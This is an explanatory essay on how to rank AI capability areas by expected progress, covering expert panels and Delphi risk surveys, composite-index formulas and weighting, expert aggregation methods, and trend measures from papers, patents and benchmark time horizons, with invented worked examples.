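The Forecasting Research Institute has run its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. The first report, by Murphy and colleagues, describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy work, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The institute surveys the panel every month and plans to continue for at least three years. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

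Each survey has a theme. The first three covered general progress, AI in scientific discovery, and AI's adoption and social effects. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute describes a later survey that included questions about economic growth and how much money people would want to give up AI for a month.

The institute plans to start repeating old questions in the second year. The same people will answer them, so it will be able to see when individuals change their minds. In AI Impacts' surveys, by contrast, some of the change in forecast dates between editions could come from having different respondents.

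The panel's questions have dates and rules for deciding the outcome, and forecasters earn more when they are accurate. But its results don't rank categories, because some forecasts are test scores and others are probabilities, and they are for different years. For example, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, and gave a 60% chance that by 2040 it would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems. To rank categories, the institute would have to ask for the probability of an equally large advance in each one over the same period.

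A ranking loses information when it keeps only experts' best guesses. In Murphy and colleagues' results, 51% of the variation across the questions that allowed a range came from experts disagreeing with one another, and 49% came from each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging the best guesses hides both. Publishing every expert's best guess would show the disagreement but not how uncertain each expert was.

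Murphy and colleagues used an unusual method to settle one question. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI and asked the experts which one the panel itself would choose in 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. They first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario, but later reworded it to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose it. These are different claims. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, they would give it no chance of winning a majority. Asking a future panel to judge could still be useful for categories without a good test, such as creativity, as long as the organisers make clear whether they want the chance of an outcome or the share of panellists who will choose it.

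### The MIT-led Delphi

A second panel produced something closer to a ranking, but it concerned harm rather than capability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three Delphi rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They rated 24 risks, how vulnerable different groups were, and who was responsible for reducing each risk.

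The list runs from loss of privacy to weapons and cyberattacks. Some of the risks aren't capabilities. "Competitive dynamics", for example, means developers or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. A high place on this list means experts expect serious harm by 2030, not that they expect a rapid advance.

The design of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is still useful because experts spread their probability across five levels of severity, each with written anchors, instead of picking a single score from 1 to 5. They did this twice, first assuming that everyone carried on as usual and then assuming "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. A score of 5, for catastrophic harm, could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like privacy or democracy.

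Saeri and colleagues admit that the kinds of harm these anchors place at one level may not be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. The dollar amounts are also odd, because treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equal puts the value of a life at $100,000. They also describe level 4 as covering losses of $100 million to $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't seem to have a level.

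The anchors didn't fit one of the risks, harm to AI systems themselves, because none of the ten areas of harm covered it. Experts were told to adapt the human rights anchors, and several replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than any view of the risk. A ranking of capabilities could easily have the same problem if organisers wrote anchors about laboratory success rates and then applied them to creativity.

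The order of the risks also depended on the question. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49 on average severity. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, though the margins of error overlap. When they named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first at 26.8%, according to IDM, while dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6%. Disinformation and influence came third on that list but was not among the five most severe risks.

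Organisers could adapt this design by replacing the levels of harm with levels of progress. They could ask each expert to divide 100 points between four outcomes for a category over two years, such as less than one doubling of task length, one to two doublings, two to four, and more than four. If the organisers defined a rapid advance as at least two doublings, the points for the last two outcomes would add up to its percentage probability. An expert who expects steady progress would then answer differently from one who expects either a breakthrough or nothing, even if both would have scored the category a 3.

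## Combining scores into a ranking

Once the experts have answered, the organisers have to turn a grid of scores into a ranking. The formula they choose can decide which category comes first.

Suppose experts have scored four hypothetical categories from 1 to 5 on each criterion. A higher score always means rapid progress is more likely, so a category with few barriers scores 5 on that criterion and one with severe barriers scores 1.

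| Invented category | Funding | Policy attention | Scale-up | Barriers (5 = few) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

D has as much support as the scale allows but faces a severe barrier. C has middling support and almost nothing in its way.

### Can money make up for a barrier?

Most composite indexes use the arithmetic mean. If x₁ to x₄ are a category's four scores, then:

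arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) / 4

D gets (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 4.00, A and B get 3.75, and C gets 3.50, so D comes first.

The main alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the fourth root:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄)^(1/4)

D now gets 125^(1/4), or 3.34, behind B (3.72), A (3.56) and C (3.41). It has dropped from first to last, although no expert has changed a score.

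Choosing between these rules means deciding whether money can make up for a barrier. Under the arithmetic mean, each point gained for money offsets a point lost to a barrier, however bad the barrier already is. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) calls this full substitutability. The review also notes that the arithmetic mean can't capture thresholds, and a barrier that stops all progress until someone solves it is a threshold.

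The geometric mean responds to proportional rather than absolute changes in scores, so if a category's barrier score falls from 2 to 1, another score has to double to make up for it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on everything. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14. Raising one of its 1s to a 2 would increase its geometric mean by 19%, while adding a point to one of the second country's scores would increase that country's geometric mean by only 4%.

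Both rules belong to a family called generalised means. These raise each score to a power p, average the results, and then undo the power:

generalised mean = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + x₃^p + x₄^p) / 4)^(1/p)

The arithmetic mean has p = 1, and the geometric mean is what the formula approaches as p nears 0. Lower values let strengths make up for less and less, until only the worst score counts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) varies p in this way to see how far an AI system's overall score depends on strong areas making up for weak ones. Here is the same exercise for the invented categories:

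| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.50 | 4.00 | D, then A and B tied, C |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 3.56 | 3.72 | 3.41 | 3.34 | B, A, C, D |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 3.33 | 3.69 | 3.33 | 2.50 | B, then A and C tied, D |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | B and C tied, A, D |

D loses its lead when p is about 0.54, roughly halfway between the arithmetic and geometric means. The minimum is too insensitive for most purposes because a category's score changes only when its worst criterion improves.

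Organisers can publish more than one of these columns. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, calculates both means and treats a large gap between them as a sign that strong results are masking a weak one. The gap is 0.66 for D and 0.03 for B. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) proposes giving each item an interval that covers different assumptions about how far strengths can offset weaknesses. In the example, B's interval would run from 3 to 3.75 and D's from 1 to 4.

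If organisers have to pick one rule, the arithmetic mean is hard to defend for these criteria. It lets high spending offset a technical barrier, even though a technical barrier is by definition one that more spending can't remove in the short run.

But the geometric mean depends heavily on the barrier scores, which experts often find hard to get right. If the experts had given D a 2 for barriers instead of a 1, its geometric mean would have been 3.98, and it would have come first instead of last. Under the arithmetic mean, the same change would only have extended its lead.

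Mixing the two rules may be the best compromise. *An Italian Gender Equality Index* (2025) describes an index that takes arithmetic means of related indicators and then combines the results with geometric means. Organisers could likewise average the scores for funding, policy attention and scale-up, which can plausibly substitute for one another, and then take the geometric mean of that average and the barrier score. C would rank first with 3.87, followed by B with 3.83, A with 2.94 and D with 2.24.

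C ranks first because of an easily missed change in weights. The organisers have treated the three kinds of support as one group and barriers as another, which raises the weight of barriers from a quarter to a half. If they gave the support group three quarters of the weight, the order would go back to B, A, C, D.

### Weights as exchange rates

With weights w₁ to w₄ that add up to 1, the two formulas become:

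weighted arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

weighted geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃ × x₄^w₄

Doubling the weight of barriers gives them 40% and each of the other criteria 20%. With the arithmetic mean, B and C then tie at 3.8, and A and D tie at 3.4.

The OECD handbook points out that in both formulas a weight works as an exchange rate, though people usually think of it as a measure of importance. With equal weights, one extra point for funding makes up for one lost point for barriers. If barriers count double, it takes two extra points for funding. The handbook's running example is the Technology Achievement Index, which rates countries on eight indicators, including patents and electricity use. Equal weights there imply that a country can make up for a 2% loss in patents by using 2% more electricity, a trade-off few people would accept if asked directly.

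Organisers could ask experts "How many points of funding would it take to make up for one point of barriers?" instead of "How important is funding?" An expert who answers "no amount would" has rejected the arithmetic mean, and the organisers should know this before they use that mean to combine scores.

Small changes in weight can change which category comes first. Suppose the organisers vary the weight of barriers and split the rest equally among the other criteria. With the arithmetic mean, D comes first if barriers get less than about 31% of the weight, B from there to 40%, and C above 40%. Equal weighting gives barriers 25%, so D loses first place if that weight rises by about six percentage points. With the geometric mean, D comes first only if barriers get less than about 18%.

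Equal weights are as much a choice as any others, though they seem neutral because nobody has to defend them. Their effect depends on how finely the organisers divide the criteria. If public and private funding were two of five equally weighted criteria, funding would count for 40% of the total without anyone having decided that it should. Correlated criteria can also give one factor extra weight, because it can raise several scores.

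The OECD describes several ways of asking people for weights. In one, called budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the criteria. This is quick and works for up to about 10 or 12 criteria, but experts may give points to whatever they want governments to act on. For example, a biologist who thinks the field needs more money might give funding 50 points even if another criterion predicts progress better.

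In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare criteria two at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four criteria make six pairs. Three comparisons would be enough to calculate the weights, and the other three reveal contradictions, such as an expert who puts funding above barriers, barriers above policy attention, and policy attention above funding. In conjoint analysis, people choose among several complete profiles instead of judging importance, and the analyst works out the weights from their choices. For a ranking of AI categories, experts could say whether a category like B or one like D is more likely to advance rapidly. This question is closer to what they know about, but the method needs many respondents.

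The choice of method can change the results substantially. On the Technology Achievement Index, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights from the analytic hierarchy process. Those weights favour technology exports and university enrolment, where Korea does well.

Statistical methods can also derive weights from correlations between the scores, but these correlations don't measure how much each criterion affects progress. The best weights would come from a record of which criteria had predicted past advances, though organisers usually don't have one.

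### Are the steps between scores equal?

A scale from 1 to 5 is ordinal if its numbers show only which score is higher. Averaging the scores adds the assumption that the step from 1 to 2 is equal to the step from 4 to 5.

D is the only category in the example with a score of 1. If the step from 1 to 2 is twice as large as the other steps, D's arithmetic mean falls to 3.75, level with A and B. If it is three times as large, D's mean falls to 3.50, and D ties with C for last place. The experts only chose numbers from a list, so we can't tell from their answers how large the step is.

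The geometric mean needs a meaningful zero as well as equal steps. If the organisers had labelled the same five answers 11 to 15 instead of 1 to 5, the order under the arithmetic mean would be the same. But the geometric means would be 13.88 for D, 13.74 for B, 13.71 for A and 13.47 for C, which moves D from last to first. It isn't clear what twice as much helpful policy would mean, whereas one budget can be twice another because money has a real zero.

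The OECD handbook shows the same problem with temperature. It builds an index from temperature and humidity by dividing each reading by the highest one. From one year to the next, one country's index rises very slightly if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls very slightly if they are in Fahrenheit.

Organisers could anchor the scores better by defining every step, on every criterion, as multiplying the expected speed of progress by the same factor, such as 1.5. Adding the scores would then correctly multiply the effects, because the scores would be logarithms of the effects. No score could represent a barrier that stops progress completely, since that would multiply the speed by zero, so organisers would have to mark any category with such a barrier separately. Experts would also find it hard to judge steps so precisely, but they would at least be trying to judge the same thing.

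Standardising is useful when criteria come in different units, such as dollars and months. One method is the z-score, which earlier helped to adjust for generous and harsh scorers. Here the organisers apply it to each criterion across the categories:

z = (score − average for the criterion) / standard deviation for the criterion

The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 1.58 for barriers, about twice as large as for the other criteria (0.71 to 0.83). Standardising gives all four criteria the same spread, so barriers lose about half their influence. The average z-scores are 0.64 for D, 0.14 for A, −0.14 for B and −0.64 for C. A and B no longer tie, because A was weak on barriers, which now count for less.

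Another method, min–max, rescales each criterion so that the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, with the rest in proportion. The arithmetic mean again gives the order D, A, B, C. But the geometric mean now gives B, C and D a score of 0, because each is lowest on at least one criterion, and A comes first with 0.50. None of the earlier rules put A alone in first place. *The Token Efficiency Index* replaces zeros with one billionth to keep the formula working. Doing that here would still leave A far ahead of the others.

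Standardising also makes each score depend on which other categories are on the list, so a category's score can fall just because the organisers added a better-funded one. If all four criteria already use the same anchored scale, it's probably better not to standardise them. Neither method fixes unequal steps, since both only shift and stretch the original scale.

### Combining the experts

The grid so far has one number in each cell, but several experts will usually have scored each cell. Suppose four of five experts gave D a 1 for barriers and the fifth gave it a 5. The median is 1 and the mean is 1.8. Using the mean instead of the median raises D's geometric mean from 3.34 to 3.87 and moves D from last place to first.

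The median is better if the fifth expert misread the scale, but it discards the panel's most valuable answer if that expert has seen unpublished results that remove the barrier. Organisers can't tell from the score which is true, so they should ask the expert before choosing a formula.

The order of the steps can also affect the score. Suppose two experts give D a 1 and a 3 for barriers and agree on everything else. Averaging their barrier scores first gives D a geometric mean of 3.98, while calculating each expert's geometric mean and then averaging gives 3.87. With arithmetic means throughout, the order doesn't change the score.

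Another approach is to have experts rank the categories themselves and then add up the ranks. Suppose three invented experts do this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | D | A | B | C |
| Expert 2 | B | D | A | C |
| Expert 3 | D | B | A | C |

D's ranks are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. B's add up to 6, A's to 8 and C's to 12, so the combined order is D, B, A, C. Adding ranks avoids the problem of one expert using higher scores than another, but it treats a small gap in scores the same as a large one.

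These experts might agree on every score in the grid. With the arithmetic mean, giving barriers 20% of the weight and splitting the rest equally produces Expert 1's order. Giving barriers 30% and still splitting the rest equally produces Expert 3's. Weights of 35% for funding, 5% for policy attention and 30% each for scale-up and barriers produce Expert 2's. If organisers collect only rankings, they can't tell whether the experts disagree about the facts or about how much each criterion matters.

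Rank sums can also reorder the remaining categories when one is removed. The OECD handbook gives an example with four countries ranked on seven indicators. Country a wins with 13 points, followed by b with 12, c with 11 and d with 6. Removing d, which came last, reverses the order of the other three, giving c 8 points, b 7 and a 6.

One way around this is to compare two categories at a time and see which one most experts rank higher. In the invented example, D beats each of the others, and B beats A by two experts to one, so the order stays the same. But pairwise majorities can form a cycle, as in the handbook's example, where c beats b, b beats a, and a beats c. No method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind, so organisers should choose a method before they see the rankings. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose the one that gives the result they expected.

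### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The methods above weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which dates from the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Cooke and Colson (2015) explain in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* that each expert answers about ten questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers already know or will learn later.

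For each question, an expert typically gives three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 95% chance of being below the third. Over many questions, about 5% of the true values should fall below an accurate expert's lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest.

An analyst can score experts by treating each one as a statistical hypothesis (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). The analyst assumes the expert's probabilities are right, then calculates the chance of a mismatch between those probabilities and the outcomes at least as large as the one observed. That chance is the expert's score for statistical accuracy.

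Suppose two more experts each answer ten test questions. For the first, five true values fall in the lower middle range, four in the upper middle range and one above the expert's highest number. This is close to what the expert claimed, so the accuracy score is about 0.68. For the second, three true values fall below the lowest number, four above the highest and only three in between. This expert's ranges are far too narrow, so the score is about 0.0001.

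The method weights each expert by accuracy multiplied by informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Accuracy usually varies much more than informativeness, so a few experts can end up with nearly all the weight.

Good evidence supports giving some experts more weight than others. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies.

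But that comparison is "in-sample", meaning that the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them, which can make the weights look better than they are. Cross-validation is fairer because analysts set the weights using some of the questions and test them on the rest. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* presents cross-validated results for 62 studies and describes them as clear support for performance weights. Some researchers have disputed the advantage, although the early criticism relied on a small sample of studies.

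Even cross-validation only shows that experts who did well on some test questions tend to do well on others. The questions that matter are about the future, and *Cross validation for the classical model* acknowledges that experts can rarely be truly tested on those. An expert could know exactly what share of protein designs worked last year and still be bad at predicting the share two years from now.

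With ten questions, luck also has a large effect on the scores. Even if two experts both judged their own uncertainty perfectly, one would get more than twice the other's accuracy score about half the time.

The method seems most useful for AI categories when experts give probabilities or predict measurable quantities. Organisers could apply the weights to scores from 1 to 5, but they would be assuming that people who estimate quantities well also use a rating scale well. It would be sensible to publish the equally weighted result next to the performance-weighted one. With the three rankings above, for example, Expert 2 would need more than 60% of the weight for B to overtake D, if the other two experts shared the rest equally. If Expert 2 earned that much weight on the test questions, readers should know that one person's answers had decided first place.

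### Measuring agreement

Kendall's W measures how much a group of rankings agree, from 0 for no overall pattern to 1 for complete agreement. The three experts' rank sums were 8 for A, 6 for B, 12 for C and 4 for D, with an average of 7.5. Squaring each sum's distance from the average and adding up the results gives:

S = (8 − 7.5)² + (6 − 7.5)² + (12 − 7.5)² + (4 − 7.5)² = 35

If the experts had agreed completely, the sums would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, and S would have been 45. W is the ratio of the two, 35/45, or about 0.78. For m experts and n categories without ties, the general formula is:

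W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

With m = 3 and n = 4, this is 420/540, which is again 0.78.

A W of 0.78 is less impressive than it sounds with only three experts. Three people ranking at random would get an average W of 0.33 and would reach 0.78 or more about one time in twenty. A lot of the experts' agreement is also about ranking C last. Their W falls to 0.44 for the other three categories, which are the ones an institute would be choosing between.

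As with Delphi, agreement doesn't make the result accurate. If C turned out to advance fastest, all three experts would have been wrong, and W would still be 0.78. Agreement is more reassuring when experts reach it separately and from different evidence.

### Giving each category a range of ranks

Many choices affect the ranking, so organisers should test how much it changes when they choose differently. The OECD handbook does this for 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index. It recalculates the index many times, each time picking at random how to standardise the data, which indicator to leave out (if any), how to combine the indicators, how to get the weights, and which of 20 experts to get them from. It then reports each country's median rank and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its ranks.

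The countries moved by almost three places on average from their original ranks. The combining rule mattered most, and on its own accounted for about a quarter of the variation in that average. The method of standardising had almost no effect. The handbook concludes that the index would not be a robust measure of technological achievement if experts disagreed about all these choices. With the rule fixed as a weighted arithmetic mean, the ranks were much more stable, and the source of the weights was the main cause of the remaining movement.

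That is a good reason to choose the combining rule by argument instead of treating it as another source of random variation. Whether money can overcome a barrier is a factual question, and averaging over both possible answers doesn't settle it.

In the invented example, organisers could use the arithmetic mean and vary the weight of barriers from 20% to 40%. To see how much the result depends on who was on the panel, they could also resample the experts by drawing three at random from the panel of three, with replacement, so that the same person can be drawn more than once. Of the 27 equally likely draws, D comes first alone in 20, B comes first alone in four, and they tie in three.

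| Category | Ranks when the weight of barriers varies | Ranks when experts are resampled | Rank under the equally weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2–4 | 2–3 | 2 |
| B | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1 |
| C | 2–4 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 1–3 | 1–2 | 4 |

A real study would vary the weights and the experts together, thousands of times, and could report the middle 90% of each category's ranks.

All three experts put C last, and resampling only reuses their opinions, so C's fixed rank in the second column doesn't justify confidence that C belongs last. With only three experts, the other ranges in that column are probably too narrow as well. More experts would help, but if they all came from the same field, resampling still couldn't show what people outside it would have said.

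### Tiers and divided panels

When the ranges overlap this much, tiers are usually easier to defend than an exact order. If the organisers keep the arithmetic mean, they could put B and D in an upper tier and A and C in a lower one. As the weight of barriers varies from 20% to 40%, B is in the top two for three quarters of the range, D for two thirds, C for a third and A for a quarter. Tiers also suit an institute that only needs to choose a few categories to study. The "Red" label in RAND's account of the Global Risk Index is such a tier, although the rule behind the ratings isn't public.

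A tiny difference in score can put two categories in different tiers. Organisers can reduce this problem by placing tier boundaries at large gaps in the scores, or by marking borderline categories. If there are no large gaps, it may be better to publish only the ranges. An exact order makes sense when the categories keep their places under every reasonable set of weights and experts.

Tiers don't solve the problem with D, which ranks first if money can make up for its barrier and last under the geometric mean. Putting D in a middle tier would suggest that it will probably advance at a moderate speed, which neither ranking implies. B is a safer choice for an institute that can't settle whether money can make up for D's barrier, because B ranks at least joint second under all the equally weighted rules in the first comparison.

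Averages hide the same kind of split between experts. Suppose three experts give D a 1 for barriers because they think the problem has no solution in sight, and three others give it a 5 because they think a new method has already solved it. The mean and the median are both 3, a score that nobody gave. With that 3, D's geometric mean is 4.40, which puts it first. The first group's scores alone would put D last at 3.34, while the second group's would put it first at 5.00. If a seventh expert joined either group, the median would move to that group's score of 1 or 5.

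Kendall's W doesn't identify the split either. If three experts rank the categories A, B, C, D and three rank them D, C, B, A, every category has the same rank sum and W is 0, even though the experts within each group agree perfectly. Organisers can find such groups by plotting every expert's answers before averaging them. They should then publish a separate ranking for each group, along with the claim they disagree about, such as whether the new method works outside the laboratory that developed it. An institute can then investigate that claim before it commits a year's work to D.

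## Ranking by measured trends instead of expert scores

A panel that can't agree on whether a barrier will fall can instead rank categories by how fast each has been advancing. This method needs no weights and no scores for funding or barriers, but it assumes that whatever has been driving a category will keep driving it for the length of the forecast. Researchers have tried it with scientific papers, patents, and AI systems' results on standard tests.

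### Papers

In *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) developed the kind of growth forecast that Rahkovsky and colleagues later applied to AI. They too grouped papers into clusters by citation. Most of these clusters, such as the one on image captioning, are much narrower than a capability category.

For each cluster, they put four measures like those in the later model on a common scale and combined them:

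score = 0.292 × recency of peak + 0.473 × newness of papers + 0.100 × shift towards citing newer work + 0.113 × papers in leading journals

This is also a composite index, but its weights come from a record of which clusters grew. The record mostly shows that growth tends to continue. Klavans and colleagues defined exceptional growth as 8% a year over three years, the same definition the later study used. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18% of those at their peak that year went on to grow that fast, compared with 1.6% of those that had peaked two years earlier.

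They judged their forecasts by a standard from an American intelligence research programme, under which at least a third of the picks should be right and the picks should include at least half of the clusters that grow exceptionally. In computing, 43% of their picks for 2014 were right, and the picks included 65% of the clusters that grew exceptionally. Random picks would have been right only about 5% of the time. The method did much worse in a group of fields that includes law, economics and political science, where only 20% of the picks were right.

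The test was a little too easy because Klavans and colleagues set the number of picks at one and a half times the number of clusters that grew, which a forecaster couldn't know in advance. The results also leave out clusters with fewer than 20 papers. When the researchers included them, the forecasts fell short of the standard in every year. New fields start small, so the method performs worst on the fields where an early warning would be most useful.

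Results for AI vary a lot. About half of the picks in computer vision and language were right, which works out to a score of 0.44. On the same measure, Rahkovsky and colleagues reported an average of 0.19 for AI clusters, and the programme's standard is equivalent to 0.25. The two results may differ because of the years tested or how each team chose its AI clusters.

The scores are also better for making a shortlist than for ordering it. Of the ten computing clusters with the highest scores in 2014, eight grew exceptionally. But the internet of things, which ranked tenth, grew fastest, at 55% a year, and the rank correlation between score and growth among the ten is only about 0.08. Ten clusters is a small sample, but Klavans and colleagues agree that the score doesn't predict a growth rate.

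A count of papers mostly measures how many researchers are working on a topic, so even a perfect forecast of that count would not be a forecast of capability. Researchers may work on a topic because it is advancing, because a funder is paying, or because the problem is proving hard. Once AI can do something well, academics may have less reason to write about it.

Many clusters are also about methods rather than capabilities. Klavans and colleagues' top AI pick in 2018 was generative adversarial networks, then a leading method for generating images. Other methods have since largely replaced them, and AI has become much better at generating images. Papers about that one method would therefore have been a poor way to track the capability.

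### Patents

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), Singh, Triulzi and Magee used patents to estimate how fast technologies improve. They took 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to mid-2015 and compared how the US and international classification systems group them. Where a class in one system shared enough patents with a class in the other, they treated the shared patents as one technology. This gave them 1,757 technologies, covering 97% of the patents.

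They then measured how central each patent was in the network of patents that cite one another. A central patent lies on many of the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. Citation habits differ between fields, so they compared each patent's position with its position in 1,000 shuffled versions of the network, and converted the result to a number from 0 to 1. A technology's centrality, X, is the average of this number across its patents, three years after each was granted.

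For 30 technologies, researchers already had long records of actual performance. Singh and colleagues used these to fit a formula, shown here without a statistical correction:

yearly improvement ≈ e^(6.217X − 4.974)

Raising X by 0.1 nearly doubles the estimated rate, because e^0.62 is about 1.86. An earlier version of the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rates, so it accounted for about 64% of the variation among the 30 technologies.

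The estimated improvement rates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for network management software. The average is 19%, and more than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year. The 20 fastest all involve software.

The number of patents in a technology explains only about 2% of the variation in the rates. Patent counts roughly track research spending, so this seems like more evidence that a category's total funding is a poor guide to how fast it advances. However, the researchers adjusted each patent's centrality for the size of its field, which may have removed some of the correlation between patent counts and the rates, so the evidence is weaker than the 2% figure suggests.

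These estimates aren't much use for ranking AI categories today, because the patents stop in 2015 and the technologies are defined too broadly. Protein design, for example, doesn't have its own entry among the 50 largest technologies. The nearest entry covers enzymes and the copying and detection of biological molecules, and its estimated improvement rate is 5.6% a year. That rate is an average over decades of laboratory work, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI tools for designing enzymes will improve. The highest estimates are for software, where they are also hardest to check because long performance records are rare.

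The boundaries between technologies also affect the rates. Many patents belonged to several overlaps, and Singh and colleagues assigned each patent to the largest of its overlaps. This changed the rates by less than half a percentage point on average, but it changed one technology's rate by 76 points.

### Measuring AI directly

Ten points on a mathematics benchmark and ten points on a driving benchmark aren't the same amount of progress, but progress on both can be measured by task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to estimate the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate in different kinds of work.

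For most benchmarks, METR needed to know how long people take on the tasks and how often each AI model succeeds. For each record-setting model, it fitted a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer, and found the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It then calculated how quickly that length doubled. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with length about as steeply as in its own software tests. When it tried this shortcut on those tests, the results were usually within 25% of the originals. METR used a different method for driving.

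| Domain | Doubling time in METR's comparison |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | About 3 months |
| Software and research tasks | About 4 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a browser | Similar to software |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | About 20 months |
| Video understanding | No meaningful figure |

At these rates, the length of tasks AI can handle grows about sixteenfold in a year in mathematics and by about half in driving. In computer use, AI could handle tasks only about a fiftieth as long as in the faster fields, but that length was growing about as quickly. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was roughly two years behind.

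These figures describe the first half of 2025, so they are more useful as an example of the method than as a current ranking. METR left out abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, partly because it lacked data on how long people take to solve them. It also noted that some of these puzzles were deliberately designed to be harder for AI than for people, so a low score on them may be weak evidence of how well AI does useful work.

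The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has newer figures for cybersecurity. It estimates the length of cyber task that AI completes 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every 8 months in AISI's November 2025 estimate and every 4.7 months in its February 2026 estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it's unclear whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

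A doubling time of eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and one of 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. A ranking made in November would have put cyber well behind software, since METR was already reporting a doubling time of about four months for software. By February the two were almost level. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks at the same 80% reliability. AISI's own cyber estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out, so the data can't show whether cyber or software was advancing faster.

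### Why the rates are hard to compare

The cyber figures also show that a test can't measure a model's limit once the model completes its hardest tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its limit could be 15 hours or 150. A category with harder tests left can then appear to be advancing faster just because researchers can still measure its progress.

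Long tasks are scarce in other tests too. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's software measurements, counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range that leading models passed through in 2025. A few unusually easy or hard tasks could have changed how fast progress appeared to be that year.

Replacing an old test also causes problems. FrontierMath's first version had errors in about 40% of its questions, and Epoch AI rescales the old scores to account for them. Anyone who compared an unadjusted old score with a new one would mistake the effect of the corrections for progress. When METR introduced a new set of software tasks in January 2026, it found the same long-run doubling time as before, 196 days. But METR (2026) hadn't retested models from before 2023, so both trends used the same figures for those models, which makes the agreement less surprising.

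A model's score can change even when the model doesn't, because it also depends on the test settings and the harness, which is the software that runs the model and connects it to tools. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on a set of difficult science questions according to its developer, but 55% when Epoch AI ran it. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in how people run the tests. Under some definitions, a ten-point difference would be enough to count as a "rapid advance".

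Limits on computing also affect the results. AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. This makes its results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length. If testers in one domain limit models tightly and testers in another let them run for days, the difference in results between the two domains will partly reflect the limits.

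Task length also works as a measure only where longer tasks are harder, and METR found that it fails for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The decline is probably this slow because a question about a long film often takes no more steps to answer than one about a short clip. Extending the decline gives a 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, which would misleadingly rank video understanding far ahead of everything else.

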